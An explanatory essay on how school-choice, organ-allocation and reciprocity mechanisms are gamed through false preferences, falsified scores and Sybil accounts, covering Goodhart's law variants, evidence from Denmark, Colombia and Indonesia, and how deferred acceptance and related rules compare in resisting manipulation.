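# Making matching and reciprocity systems resistant to gaming

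## Allocating by measured proxies, and the ways it is gamed

A *matching mechanism* is a rule for deciding, from reports and measurements, who is paired with whom or who gets what. The *matcher* is the person, body or program that chooses the assignment. Public bodies and private networks use such rules to assign children to schools, donated organs to patients, papers to reviewers and subsidies to projects, usually where money cannot or should not decide the outcome. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) cites a count by Neilson in which 60% of countries with more than two million residents run at least one centralised system for assigning students to schools. A *reciprocity mechanism* is a related rule that gives more to those recorded as having given more.

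All of these rules rely on *proxies*, measured quantities that stand in for what the system is meant to serve, because nobody can directly measure how much a child would gain from a school or how generous a stranger has been. People then try to improve their measured standing. *Gaming* is any action that does so without improving what the proxy stands for.

When a popular school has more applicants than seats, the education authority orders them by *priority*, a rank or score that decides who goes first when places are scarce. Priority often depends on the child's registered address. A liver for transplant goes to a patient high on a waiting list, which is ordered by a score based on health status and current treatment. A file-sharing network may have no central authority, so each computer records how much data the others have uploaded to it and sends its own data first to the heaviest uploaders.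 Address, medical score and upload record are reasonable proxies as long as nobody tries to manipulate them.

### Four places where gaming enters

Preferences are the easiest thing to misreport. School systems ask families to rank schools, and under the rule Boston used for years (immediate acceptance, or the "Boston mechanism"), each school first fills its seats from the students who ranked it first. A family that honestly ranks an oversubscribed school first and doesn't get in may find its second choice already full, so families that understand the rule put a safer school first. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models a population with both kinds of family and shows that sincere students in effect lose priority to sophisticated ones. *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms* (Dur, Hammond and Morrill, 2018) puts the sophisticated students' advantage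 at 9.6 percentage points. But *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) finds that in large markets where many students share the same priority, many sincere students do better under the Boston rule than under its main alternative, deferred acceptance, and many sophisticated students do worse. Deferred acceptance is *strategy-proof* for applicants, meaning that none of them can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever others do.

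Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, distinguish soft information, such as tastes, which a person can misstate without effort or expense, from information that takes effort or money to falsify, such as scores. A person's *natural score* is the one they have when they do nothing to alter the measurement. *Falsification* is spending effort or money to show a different score, and a rule is *falsification-proof* if the gain from doing so never exceeds the effort or money spent. A strategy-proof rule need not be falsification-proof. Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing the System*, prove this for deferred acceptance, under which families have no reason to lie about which school they prefer but may gain by lying about where they live.

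When a Danish reform gave the home address more weight in high-school admissions, address changes before the application deadline roughly doubled, from a base of about 0.6% of applicants, and only in areas where a new address could help. Among applicants from the upper half of the local income distribution, the increase was over 160%. Copenhagen then began to refuse address changes by minors without further proof of residence, and the extra moves there almost vanished, which is good evidence that they had taken place only on paper. Those who gained were mostly better-off families living far from the popular schools. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues re-ran the admissions without the suspect moves and found that about a quarter of the students who had not enrolled in their first-listed school would have had an offer from it. The harm fell on lower-income families.

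The harm from a false priority claim at one school can also spread to another. Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, give a small example with two schools, *a* and *b*, of one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both prefer *a* to *b*, and student 3 wants only *b*. At *a*, student 1 ranks above student 2. At *b*, the order is 2, 3, 1. With honest priorities, student 1 gets *a*, student 2 gets *b* and student 3 gets nothing. If student 2 makes a false claim that lifts her to the top at *a*, she takes that seat. Student 1 then falls back on *b*, loses there to student 3, and ends up with no school. Student 3, who did nothing, gains a place. An honest student may thus benefit from someone else's lie, and the student it harms may not know that anyone lied.

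Authorities that look for false claims find them. Southend-on-Sea City Council, England, investigated eight suspicious applications in one year, judged seven fraudulent and withdrew the offers. Bansal and colleagues recount that in Ahmedabad, India, false income claims led to cancelled admissions in places reserved for low-income families, and that reporters then asked who would fill the empty seats.

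Medical scores can be gamed in the same way, though the doctor is often the one who alters them. Some doctors escalate a patient's treatment to raise the patient's priority, which pushes other patients down the list. Manipulation can also reduce the supply of organs. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) cites an estimate that organ donation fell by 20% to 40% after transplant providers in Germany were found to have manipulated the liver list.

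A participant can also game the system by posing as several participants, which is called a *Sybil attack*. In a file-sharing network, a user with a bad record can come back under a new name with a clean one, or run two accounts that vouch for each other's uploads. Two separate people can get the same result by colluding to vouch for each other. If a subsidy depends on the number of supporters, a project's owner can split one gift among ten accounts. These schemes draw bandwidth or money from a common pool, which harms the people who actually contributed to it. Checking that each record is internally correct does not help much, because the two accounts may actually have uploaded files to each other.

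The last entry point for gaming is the organisations that handle applications. An *intermediary* is an organisation that carries out part of the allocation and is judged by metrics of its own. A school that the government ranks by exam results has a reason to discourage weak applicants, and organisations that recover organs from donors face similar temptations when a regulator grades them on their recovery figures. Acting on these incentives improves the organisation's standing but harms the people whose cases would worsen its figures, even if every applicant has been truthful. The matcher can also be corrupt or make mistakes. According to *Credibility in school choice*, an official in Huaihua, China, got over 200 children into public primary schools for which they were not eligible between 2017 and 2020. In 2019 and 2020, an error in the grading system affected over 100 students' applications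 to Boston's selective schools. That was a mistake, not gaming, but an applicant who has only a rejection letter can hardly tell the difference.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The popular wording of *Goodhart's law*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) notes that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first. Under Campbell's law, the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law doesn't cover this second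 effect. After the German liver scandal, the score was a worse guide to need, and fewer livers were available for transplant.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal *G*, can observe only a metric *M*, and accepts every case in which *M* reaches some cutoff. It distinguishes four ways *M* and *G* can diverge.

In the *regressional* variant the metric is the goal plus noise, *M* = *G* + error, and whoever selects for high *M* also selects for lucky errors. Suppose that ability among applicants to a selective school follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and that the entrance exam adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 5. The best estimate of the ability behind a mark *m* is

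$$E[G \mid M=m] = 60 + \frac{10^2}{10^2+5^2}\,(m-60).$$

An applicant with a mark of 85 has an expected ability of 80. The other five points are luck, and nobody has cheated.

The *extremal* variant concerns cases far outside the range in which the metric was shown to work. A hospital might fit a score for the benefit of a transplant to ordinary patients, among whom sicker people gain more. Some patients with the highest scores may be too ill to survive the operation, but a rule that always serves the highest score would select them. The model may be too simple for extreme cases, or the relationship between illness and benefit may itself change there.

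In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A housing office might notice that tenants who once took a budgeting course pay their rent on time, give priority to applicants who have completed it, and then enrol everybody on the waiting list. If the earlier tenants paid on time because careful people chose to take the course, and the course itself did little, completing it no longer shows who is careful, and tenants are no more likely to pay on time.

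The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. The Danish address changes belong to the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. The regulator rewards a metric, and the other party changes something that affects the metric but has nothing to do with the goal, such as a school applicant's entry in the population register.

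*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Both objections partly apply to allocation. "Adversarial" would cover both a parent who ranks a safe school first and an official who admits 200 ineligible children. No single remedy fits both cases, which is why we also ask where the gaming enters.

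### Noise and gaming need different cures

Noise is the easier problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for it with Bayes' rule, as the formula above does. If the error has the same distribution for everybody, the correction shrinks all marks towards the mean but keeps their order, so the school should still admit from the top. A second exam with independent errors would improve the ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal determines whether pushing the metric further becomes useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harms it (the strong form). Exam luck with thin tails is mostly benign. But if a few medical records contain enormous errors, a rule that serves the highest scores will fill the top of the list with those errors.

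Suppose one applicant with a natural score of 70 pays to have it inflated to 80, while an honest applicant has 78. The Bayesian correction turns the 80 into 76 and the 78 into 74.4, so the wrong applicant still wins. If the school learns that half of its applicants inflate by ten points and takes five points off everybody, the order doesn't change. Repeating the measurement doesn't help either if the second reading comes from the same doctored source. For example, checking a register again will return the same false address.

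The usual cure for noise can even make gaming worse. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues write a student's priority as

$$p = w\,p_{\text{manip}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{exog}},$$

where the first component is one that the student can manipulate, the second is not, and *w* is the weight on the first. A statistician with clean historical data would raise *w* if the manipulable component predicted the goal well. But *w* also sets the return on manipulation, so the data that justified the weight stop describing the applicants once the weight is in force.

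Scott Garrabrant's original 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, offers a separate remedy for each variant. It recommends choosing a proxy that tracks the goal more closely to reduce regressional error, while still picking the highest value. It recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it in the causal case, and settling for a high value within the familiar range in the extremal case. It offers little against adversaries beyond keeping the proxy secret, and Garrabrant admits that the problem is poorly understood. Economists have since made more progress on it, at least where falsification has a known cost.

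### What a designer has to trade

A designer wants the places to go to the right people, little burden on honest participants, and no benefit from gaming. Usually it isn't possible to have all three. A school could ignore addresses, which would place no burden on honest families and leave no address to fake, but it would lose whatever made addresses useful for allocating places. Copenhagen kept using addresses but demanded proof, which means more paperwork for anyone who has really moved and more checking for the city. A strict cutoff on an unchecked score would allocate places very well if everybody were honest, because the score alone decides who gets one. For the same reason, it tempts everyone just below the cutoff to inflate their score. Letting the chance of a place rise gradually with the score removes that temptation, but some people below the old cutoff then get places and some above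 it do not.

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, the designer maximises a weighted sum of the value of getting prizes to the right people, the participants' own welfare and, as a negative, the wider social damage from falsification. Under some cost structures, a rule that tolerates falsification sorts people better than any falsification-proof rule, and they call the allocative value lost by insisting on honesty its price. Under those same cost structures, however, every participant, whatever their natural score, is better off with the best falsification-proof rule. The case for such a rule is strongest when the designer gives weight to participants' welfare or to the social damage, when falsifying is expensive, and when the score was only loosely related to merit in the first place.

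Real systems have constraints that the model leaves out. Manheim lists speed, simplicity, fairness and trust alongside resistance to corruption, and these conflict with one another. For example, keeping a criterion secret makes it harder to game, but it also makes rejected applicants less likely to accept it as fair.

The order of a designer's decisions matters because early choices determine what later ones must repair. The designer first estimates how much gaming to expect, since a defence may do more harm than the gaming it prevents. Next, the designer chooses the matching rule; a good one removes the reward for reporting false preferences, without any checking. Then come the rule that turns scores into places and, in systems built on reciprocity or matched funding, the rule that credits contributions without rewarding fake ones or fake contributors. If no single proxy will do, the designer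 has to decide how to combine several, and after that how far the matcher may go in optimising the result. Hiding or varying the measure can make the remaining gaming harder, but it makes the system less open. An *audit*, a costly check of a report or outcome against evidence that the reporting party does not control, is best planned last, when it is clear which claims can still change who gets a place.

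## Estimating how much gaming to expect

Before anyone applies, a designer can start estimating how much gaming to expect by listing every input to the system, including those that officials supply. The estimate depends on who controls each input, what it takes to alter it, what altering it gains, and what evidence could contradict it. The table below lists these facts for Danish high-school admissions after 2012, when travel time began to decide who got into an oversubscribed school. The rules are as Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues describe them, but some entries on what it takes to alter an input and what evidence could contradict it are inferences from those rules.

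| Input | Who controls it | Cost of altering it | Gain from altering it | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | The family, though the municipality must approve a minor's move without a parent | A few minutes online, a host willing to lend an address, changes to taxes and benefits, a possible fine | Shorter travel time, so higher priority at a full school | A lease, removal bills, the cost of commuting to the current school |
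| Ranking of up to five schools | The family | Nothing | A safer first choice can avoid a bad placement, because Denmark used immediate acceptance | None, since only the family knows what it prefers |
| Travel time | The regional committee, using a public journey planner | For the family, the cost of a new address; for an official, the risk of exposure | Higher priority | A repeat of the calculation |
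| Number of places | Largely the school itself | Rooms and staff for extra students | More students, and the grant that comes with each | Enrolment counts, a visit to the building |
| Final list of offers | The regional committee | The risk of exposure | A favour to a particular child | A re-run of the rule on the stored addresses and rankings |

The last row is easy to forget because applicants have no part in it. *Credibility in school choice* argues that a centralised system has a credibility problem whenever its operator can change assignments without being detected.

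The address row looks the most dangerous. The student's current school retrieves the address from the national population register, so a family that wants to use a false one must change its official address for all its dealings with the state. That is more trouble than lying on an application form, but not much more if a relative lives near the school the family wants.

Some inputs are much harder to game. Perez-Richet and Skreta, in *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, treat age, gender, date of birth and race as labels that nobody can falsify. For race, this depends on who records it. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues cite Aygün and Bó (2021), who found that applicants under Brazilian university quotas reported their racial background strategically. A date of birth copied from a register avoids this problem because applicants don't supply it themselves.

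The cost column should hold more than money. Perez-Richet and Skreta count technical costs, the psychological discomfort of lying and expected penalties. Suppose a place is worth *v* to a family, a false address raises its chance of getting the place by Δ*p*, the trouble and discomfort come to *c*, and the authority catches the lie with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*. Leaving aside the chance of losing the place on discovery, the family gains from lying if

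$$\Delta p \cdot v > c + qF.$$

A family that values a place at €3,000 and could raise its chance of getting it from 20% to 90% by lying would gain €2,100 on average. If the trouble of lying is equivalent to €200 and there is a 5% risk of a €1,000 fine, the expected cost is €250, which leaves a net gain of €1,850. A family that already has a 95% chance can gain at most €150, less than the cost of lying. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues prove more generally that, when admission cutoffs are fixed, a family's optimal amount of deception never falls as the manipulable input gets more weight and never rises as deception gets more expensive. When many families change their behavior, the cutoffs change too, which can raise or lower any one family's incentive to lie.

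### Counting cases at a cut-off

Once a system is running, its own records may show gaming. Suppose a subsidy goes to households with a poverty score below 40, where a lower score means a poorer household. Judging by the bands further away, each one-point band near the cut-off should hold about 1,000 households, but the band just below 40 holds 1,600 and the one just above 40 holds 400. An excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off is called *bunching*. Chance can't plausibly explain it here, because a count of about 1,000 typically varies by about 32 (its square root), and both of these counts are off by 600.

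The simplest reading is that 600 households moved from just outside the cut-off to just inside it. That would be 60% of those who belonged just outside, and 37.5% of those now just inside. The test does not identify which of the 1,600 they are. It also misses any household that went from 45 to 35, since it doesn't land next to the cut-off. The result also depends on the expected figure of 1,000 households on each side. If the right figure were 1,200, the excess inside would be 400 and the shortfall outside 800, so at least half of the shortfall would need some other explanation.

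Several innocent processes leave similar marks:

- Households just above the line may not bother to register. This empties the outer band without filling the inner one, which is a reason to look at the two gaps separately.
- A score built from a handful of yes-or-no answers can pile up at certain values even if every answer is true.
- Households just outside may appeal and get real errors corrected, while households just inside keep quiet about errors in their favour.
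- Interviewers may give people the benefit of the doubt when an answer is unclear.
- Some households may really have cut their working hours to stay eligible. That costs the programme money, but the score is still accurate.

The easiest check is to run the same count for a year before the cut-off mattered, or at another score where nothing is at stake. If a pile-up comes from how the score is calculated rather than from gaming, it will appear there too.

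The best-known example is from Colombia, where in the 1990s the government began to score poor households from a census and use the scores to decide who could receive social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, followed the scores over time. At first, some local politicians timed the household interviews around local elections, which a count at the threshold would not have revealed. Then a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold, coinciding with the release of the scoring formula to local officials.

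The timing of the break rules out most of the innocent explanations, because lenient interviewers, households that didn't register and a formula that produces some scores more often than others should all have caused a break from the start. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials were altering scores to win votes. Camacho and Conover measured deterrents to cheating by the number of community organisations in a municipality and the circulation of the main newspaper, on the view that better-informed residents keep officials in check. Neither measure varies over time in their data, so they can help to explain differences between places but not the sudden appearance of the break.

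### Counting moves against a comparison group

People rarely know a school's admission cut-off in advance, because the travel time of the last student admitted depends on who else applies. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues therefore compared students across places and years. They split 147,903 students who applied to high school between 2009 and 2017 by where they lived at the start of their last school year. One group lived in the quarter of municipalities with the most demand for places relative to enrolment, and the other lived elsewhere. Until 2011 the committees had only vague instructions to consider distance, so families could not predict how a new address would affect admission. From 2012 families in both groups could predict this, but only those in the high-demand municipalities had much reason to care.

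Before the reform, the two groups differed by 0.02 percentage points in the share of applicants who changed address between 1 October and the 1 March deadline. Afterwards they differed by 0.60 points. The extra moves clustered in the month before the deadline. Students two years away from applying showed no such change, which makes a general shift in moving habits unlikely. Families also weren't just bringing forward moves they would have made before the school year anyway. About half of the extra moves were to a relative's home.

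The estimate depends heavily on which moves are counted. The doubling reported for Denmark concerns students who moved without the rest of their household, from a base of 0.6%. For all address changes, the base is 3.1%, and the estimated increase is less than a fifth and hard to distinguish from zero. Moves by several members of a household did not increase. A designer who had looked only at the total might have concluded that there was no gaming.

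Gaming also varied around the average. Moves rose by 1.9 points among the fifth of applicants who lived farthest from the school they listed first, but did not rise among applicants to the least popular schools. At some schools, more than one student in ten seems to have changed address strategically.

Dividing the extra address changes in a group by all address changes in that group gives the probability that a particular move was gaming. This was about 70% for sons of parents with above-median income and education, and about 6% for sons of parents below both medians.

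According to the paper's abstract, about a quarter of the rejected students lost an offer because of manipulation, but the analysis in the body supports a weaker claim. In 150 simulations, an average of 26% of the students who did not enrol in their first-listed school (range 18% to 33%) lived closer to it than an admitted student had lived before making a suspect move. Several rejected students can be counted because of the same admitted student, so the number of places lost must be smaller. A separate simulation re-ran the admissions with the suspect movers at their old addresses. The students who gained would have had classmates with grades about 0.19 standard deviations higher.

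Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues also surveyed applicants in 2020 and 2021, with response rates of only about 20% and 15%. Around 13% had considered changing address to improve their chances. Asked in 2021 for their reasons against it, 32% of those who had considered it felt sure enough of a place already, 22% feared getting caught, and 16% had nowhere to move to. These reasons roughly correspond to the terms of the inequality above. The paper concludes that fear of detection was the main deterrent, but respondents cited lack of need more often.

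### False answers and real changes

People can respond to a measure by lying about what it measures or by changing what they own or do. Lies corrupt the data, but real changes can also waste resources. For example, England and Scotland once taxed houses by their number of windows, a visible sign of wealth, and people boarded windows up.

Many governments now use *proxy-means tests*, which predict a household's income from its assets and living conditions. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment conducted within Indonesia's actual test. In 2015, census takers visited 25 million households to decide who would qualify for benefits. In randomly chosen provinces they asked about flat-screen televisions, and in the others about the number of rooms. A second randomization determined whether they asked about active SIM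 cards or a modern toilet. Most questions had carried over from the previous census, so households could reasonably expect to be asked the new ones again.

About six months later, a separate national survey of roughly 290,000 households asked about all four items. Where the census had asked about televisions, 1.7 percentage points fewer households reported owning one, a drop of about 15% relative to the 11% average. The other three census questions had no detectable effect. A year later, the television effect had disappeared.

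Purchases would have had to fall by 61% in those six months to reduce ownership by as much as the survey answers implied. Records from retailers covering 85% to 90% of the market showed no fall, and the estimates rule out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the reported decline in ownership was therefore a change in what people told the interviewer.

This is strong evidence that the census did not put people off buying televisions, but much weaker evidence that they answered it honestly. Some households apparently hid their televisions even from the survey, which had no connection with benefits. The experiment did not measure what people told the census takers, who did have benefits to offer, and Banerjee and colleagues point to earlier studies that found misreporting in such censuses. The questions were also still new when the experiment ended. The final list of beneficiaries came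 into use only in early 2017, so households had little chance to see who had lost out and guess why.

### When doctors alter the score

In the German liver scandal, transplant providers exaggerated how ill their patients were. Bolton (2018) estimates that organ donation fell by 20% to 40% afterwards. That figure measures the public's reaction, not how many patients had false scores. Some of the fall may also have had other causes, since the estimate compares donation before and after the scandal without using a second country as a comparison.

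Even so, given the figure, a designer should count the participation lost when gaming is exposed as well as the places that gaming misdirects. Suppose a country has 1,000 donated organs a year, and false scores send 50 of them to the wrong patients. Those 50 organs still save somebody. If exposure then reduces donation by 20%, 200 organs are never transplanted, which is a larger loss.

Gaming is harder to judge in US heart transplants, because it may involve no false statement. A patient's priority depends partly on current treatment, and someone on a temporary heart pump generally ranks above someone on drugs alone, so a doctor can raise a patient's priority by choosing the pump. Perez-Richet and Skreta count a priority obtained through escalated treatment as a falsified score. But the treatment really took place, so the hospital's records will confirm it. To challenge the score, a designer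 would have to check whether the patient needed the treatment, using test results that do not depend on the doctor's choice. The designer could compare how often doctors used the pump on patients with similar test results before and after the rule began to reward it. However, better devices or sicker patients would also increase its use, and a doctor who honestly believes in early intervention looks the same in the data as one who is gaming the list.

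### Why some systems attract more gaming

People can game a rule only if they know what to alter. Danish applicants hardly responded while the distance rule was vague, and the break in Colombia's data appeared when officials got the formula. Indonesia kept its formula secret and based it on 34 household characteristics and assets, so a family could guess that a television counted against it but not by how much. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that the test would act like a 15% tax on consumption for a household that fully understood it, which is easily enough to change behaviour. They suspect that simpler rules, such as an early one by the charity GiveDirectly that selected households with thatched roofs, do more damage.

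A lie is likely only if the person would gain a lot from it and could hide the truth from an interviewer. The Indonesian researchers estimate that denying they had a television would have raised many owners' chance of benefits by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 for the other items. Interviewers usually walk through the house, where they can see the rooms and the toilet, but a television can be hidden under a tarpaulin. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and with only four questions it is hard to separate the effect of how much people gain from a lie from the effect of how easy it is to get away with.

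The amount of gaming also depends on who alters the inputs. A family can fake its own address, but an official who knows the formula can change many scores, and a competitive election gives the official a reason to. When an intermediary or official controls an input, I expect gaming to affect many cases at once.

Gaming can grow or fade over time, so a low level in the first year is weak evidence about the level in the fifth. In Denmark, the gap between high-demand areas and the rest widened in the years after 2012, perhaps because families learned how the rule worked, or because each extra mover made it harder for the others to get in honestly. In Indonesia, the false answers faded within a year.

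### Planning without evidence

New systems have no record of gaming, and the operators of many old ones have never looked for it, so a lack of known cases mostly reflects how little anyone has searched. Generalising from selected cases can make gaming look more common than it is. Southend's council found fraud in most of the applications it investigated, but it investigated only those that already looked suspicious.

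Random checks are better, but small ones often miss rare gaming. Suppose 0.6% of applicants use a false address, as the Danish estimate suggests for high-demand areas, and that a check always detects one. A random check of 100 applicants would find nothing 55% of the time. At a school where one applicant in ten uses a false address, a random check of 30 would find nothing only 4% of the time. It makes sense to check first where the table shows a large gain at a low cost.

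A designer without data can still set limits on the estimate. Suppose a city has 10,000 applicants, and 500 of them would not get into their preferred school but have a relative who lives close enough to qualify them. The number of false addresses is then between 0 and 500. The designer can ask whether a defence would be worth having at 50 false addresses and at 250. If it would be worth having at both, a better estimate would not change the decision.

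Requiring proof of a move also burdens honest families and the staff who check the documents. If 0.6% of applicants move alone for genuine reasons, the requirement affects 60 honest families in that city, whether it stops 50 false moves or 250. Copenhagen put each move on hold while it examined the documents, so a family that had really moved could miss the 1 March deadline. A caseworker there told the researchers that the reviews put the office under considerable time pressure.

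If the answers differ, the designer's best course is to prepare to measure gaming by saving a year or two of data from before the rule is announced and, if possible, introducing the rule in some districts earlier than others. Later counts can then be compared with the earlier data and across districts. This works for addresses, incomes and treatments, because false ones leave traces, but not for a family's ranking of schools, because no document can contradict a stated preference. The designer should therefore assume that families will misstate their preferences whenever doing so helps them, and choose a matching rule that gives them no advantage from it.

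## Choosing a matching rule that does not reward false preferences

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both rank the schools A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. The priority order is 1, 2, 3 at A and 2, 3, 1 at B. C takes whoever is left.

The Boston rule goes through the lists one rank at a time and makes every admission final. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, also starts with first choices, but a school only holds a seat for a student provisionally. If someone with higher priority applies later, the school releases the student it was holding, who then applies to the next school on her list. Seats become final when nobody has anywhere left to apply. With honest lists, the two rules run like this:

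| Round | Boston | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A admits 1 and rejects 2; B admits 3 | A holds 1 and rejects 2; B holds 3 |
| 2 | 2 asks for B, which is full | 2 applies to B, which holds 2 and releases 3 |
| 3 | 2 gets C | 3 applies to A, which keeps 1 |
| 4 | | 3 gets C |

Under the Boston mechanism, student 2 ends up at C even though she has the highest priority at B, because B had already given its seat to student 3 by the time she applied. If she had listed B first, she would have beaten student 3 in the first round, so lying would have gotten her a better school. Under deferred acceptance, she gets B by telling the truth. Asking for A first doesn't hurt her chances at B, because her priority there counts just as much in round 2 as in round 1.

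This is most of the reason deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students. A full proof also has to rule out indirect gains, in which one student's application pushes a second student elsewhere and so opens a seat. Dubins and Freedman (1981) and Roth (1982) proved that no such gain exists when students can list every school they would accept and schools have simple capacity limits. The result is also *stable*, meaning that no student prefers another school that has an empty seat or has admitted somebody with lower priority.

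### A false score still works

Now suppose student 3 registers a false address near B and moves ahead of student 2 there, so B's order becomes 3, 2, 1. All three students still rank the schools honestly. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, as before. Student 2 then applies to B, but B now keeps student 3, so student 2 goes to C.

Student 3 has gained a seat with a truthful list and a false score, and no other list would get Student 2 into B. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof but not falsification-proof, so Denmark could have adopted it and still had false addresses. The final offers wouldn't look suspicious either, because the Boston mechanism makes the same offers when everyone is honest about everything.

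Deferred acceptance also protects only one side of the market. This matters little if the law fixes the schools' priorities, but hospitals that recruit junior doctors submit their own rankings. Roth (1985) showed that no stable rule makes honest ranking the best strategy for institutions with several places to fill. Until 1998, the US clearinghouse for medical residents used a version that favoured hospitals, under which neither side could safely be honest. It then adopted a version based on proposals by applicants, which made honesty safe for them. Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, prove that the stable rule that is best for applicants is also the one most open to manipulation by institutions.

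### Two other strategy-proof rules

*Random serial dictatorship* puts the students in a random order and lets each take their favourite of the remaining schools. Nobody gains by naming a different school, and there is no score to falsify because the rule ignores priorities. It therefore also gives up whatever the priorities were meant to achieve. If the order is 3, 2, 1, student 3 takes B, student 2 takes A, and student 1 gets C despite having the highest priority at A. That may be acceptable if the priorities were arbitrary, but not if they kept siblings together.

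*Top trading cycles* keeps the priorities but lets students trade them. Each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. These links always form at least one closed loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school they point to, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining seats.

Trading changes the outcome if student 1 prefers B to A. Under deferred acceptance, students 1 and 3 apply to B, which keeps student 3. Student 1 then applies to A and displaces student 2, who applies to B and displaces student 3, who ends up at C. This leaves student 1 at A and student 2 at B, although each prefers the other's school. Under top trading cycles, student 1 points to B, B points to student 2, student 2 points to A, and A points to student 1, so students 1 and 2 get the schools they want. Student 3 still gets C, but can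 now complain that B admitted student 1, who has lower priority there.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of New York City's students could have had a school they ranked higher than the one deferred acceptance gave them. A variant called *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* tries to recover such gains. It looks for claims that displaced another student without winning the seat, such as student 3's claim to B, then removes those claims and runs the procedure again. This produces the same swap, but the variant is not strategy-proof.

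Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but it can make a false priority claim more valuable than it would be under deferred acceptance. Suppose student 1 still prefers B, and student 3 now ranks the schools A, B, C and falsely claims to have a sibling at B, which puts him at the top there. Deferred acceptance would give student 3 B. Under top trading cycles, he trades his false claim to B for student 1's genuine claim to A and gets his first choice. Checking the priority claims that students admitted to A made at that school would not catch him, because his false claim was at B. A designer who expects many false claims therefore has a reason to prefer deferred acceptance, even though it misses some swaps.

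### Comparing rules that people can still manipulate

Many authorities adopt a strategy-proof rule but limit the length of the list, which again rewards false preferences. If students in the original example can list only two schools, student 3's honest list of B and A leaves him with nothing under deferred acceptance. If he lists B and C instead, he gets C. New York City let students list 12 of more than 500 options and advised them to rank by their true preferences. Between 20% and 30% of students filled all 12 lines, and this advice was not always best for those who would have accepted a thirteenth option.

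Pathak and Sönmez wanted a way to compare imperfect matching rules. They call a set of preferences and priorities vulnerable under a rule if at least one participant could gain by lying while the others are honest. One rule is *more manipulable* than another if every set that is vulnerable under the second rule is also vulnerable under the first, and at least one set is vulnerable only under the first.

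Their main example is Chicago, where over 14,000 students applied in 2009 for 3,040 seats at nine selective high schools. Each student could list four schools, and the district ran the Boston rule with a single priority order based on a composite score. Before sending offers, officials looked at the results and found that high-scoring students had missed out merely because of how they had ordered their lists, like student 2 in the example above.

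The district threw out the results and asked everyone to rank the schools again under a new rule, serial dictatorship in order of score. This rule gives the same result as deferred acceptance when all schools use the same priority order. But it still considered only four choices. The district told students to rank honestly but also to identify schools where they had a reasonable chance. Students would not have needed the second piece of advice if their lists had been unlimited.

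By Pathak and Sönmez's test, the old rule was more manipulable than the new one, and deferred acceptance is more manipulable when students can list fewer schools. Chicago therefore improved its rule further in 2010, when it let students list six schools instead of four. Pathak and Sönmez also prove that, if students have a complete ranking of the schools, the old Chicago rule is at least as manipulable as any rule that meets one modest condition: no student misses her first choice while that school has an empty seat or admits somebody with a lower score.

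England made a similar change. Its 2007 School Admissions Code banned "first preference first" rules, under which some or all schools in an area gave priority to children who had ranked them first. (If all the schools do this, it is the Boston rule.) In an earlier working paper with the same title, Pathak and Sönmez (2011) cite a survey in which 47 local authorities used such rules in 2006, while 101 used "equal preference" systems, which they treat as versions of deferred acceptance. Authorities that switched often kept their lists short. Brighton and Hove still allowed three choices among at least nine schools, and Kent went from three to four in a county with 99 secondary schools. Both changes count as improvements under the test, but a family in Kent that honestly listed four very popular schools could still get none of them.

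The test is strict about which rules it can compare, but it doesn't measure how much manipulation to expect. A case in which one student could gain counts the same as a case in which a thousand could. HEC Lausanne's *Gaming the system* describes an alternative by Bonkoungou and Nesterov, who count how many participants could gain by lying, assuming each has the necessary information and the others are honest. A designer would also want to know how much participants could gain and how hard it is to find a lie that works, which this count doesn't show.

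Some economists defend the Boston rule. Pathak and Sönmez cite three papers with examples in which families do better under it than under deferred acceptance when every family strategizes well. They reply that these results depend heavily on the assumptions, and that the public in Chicago and England clearly disliked having to strategize.

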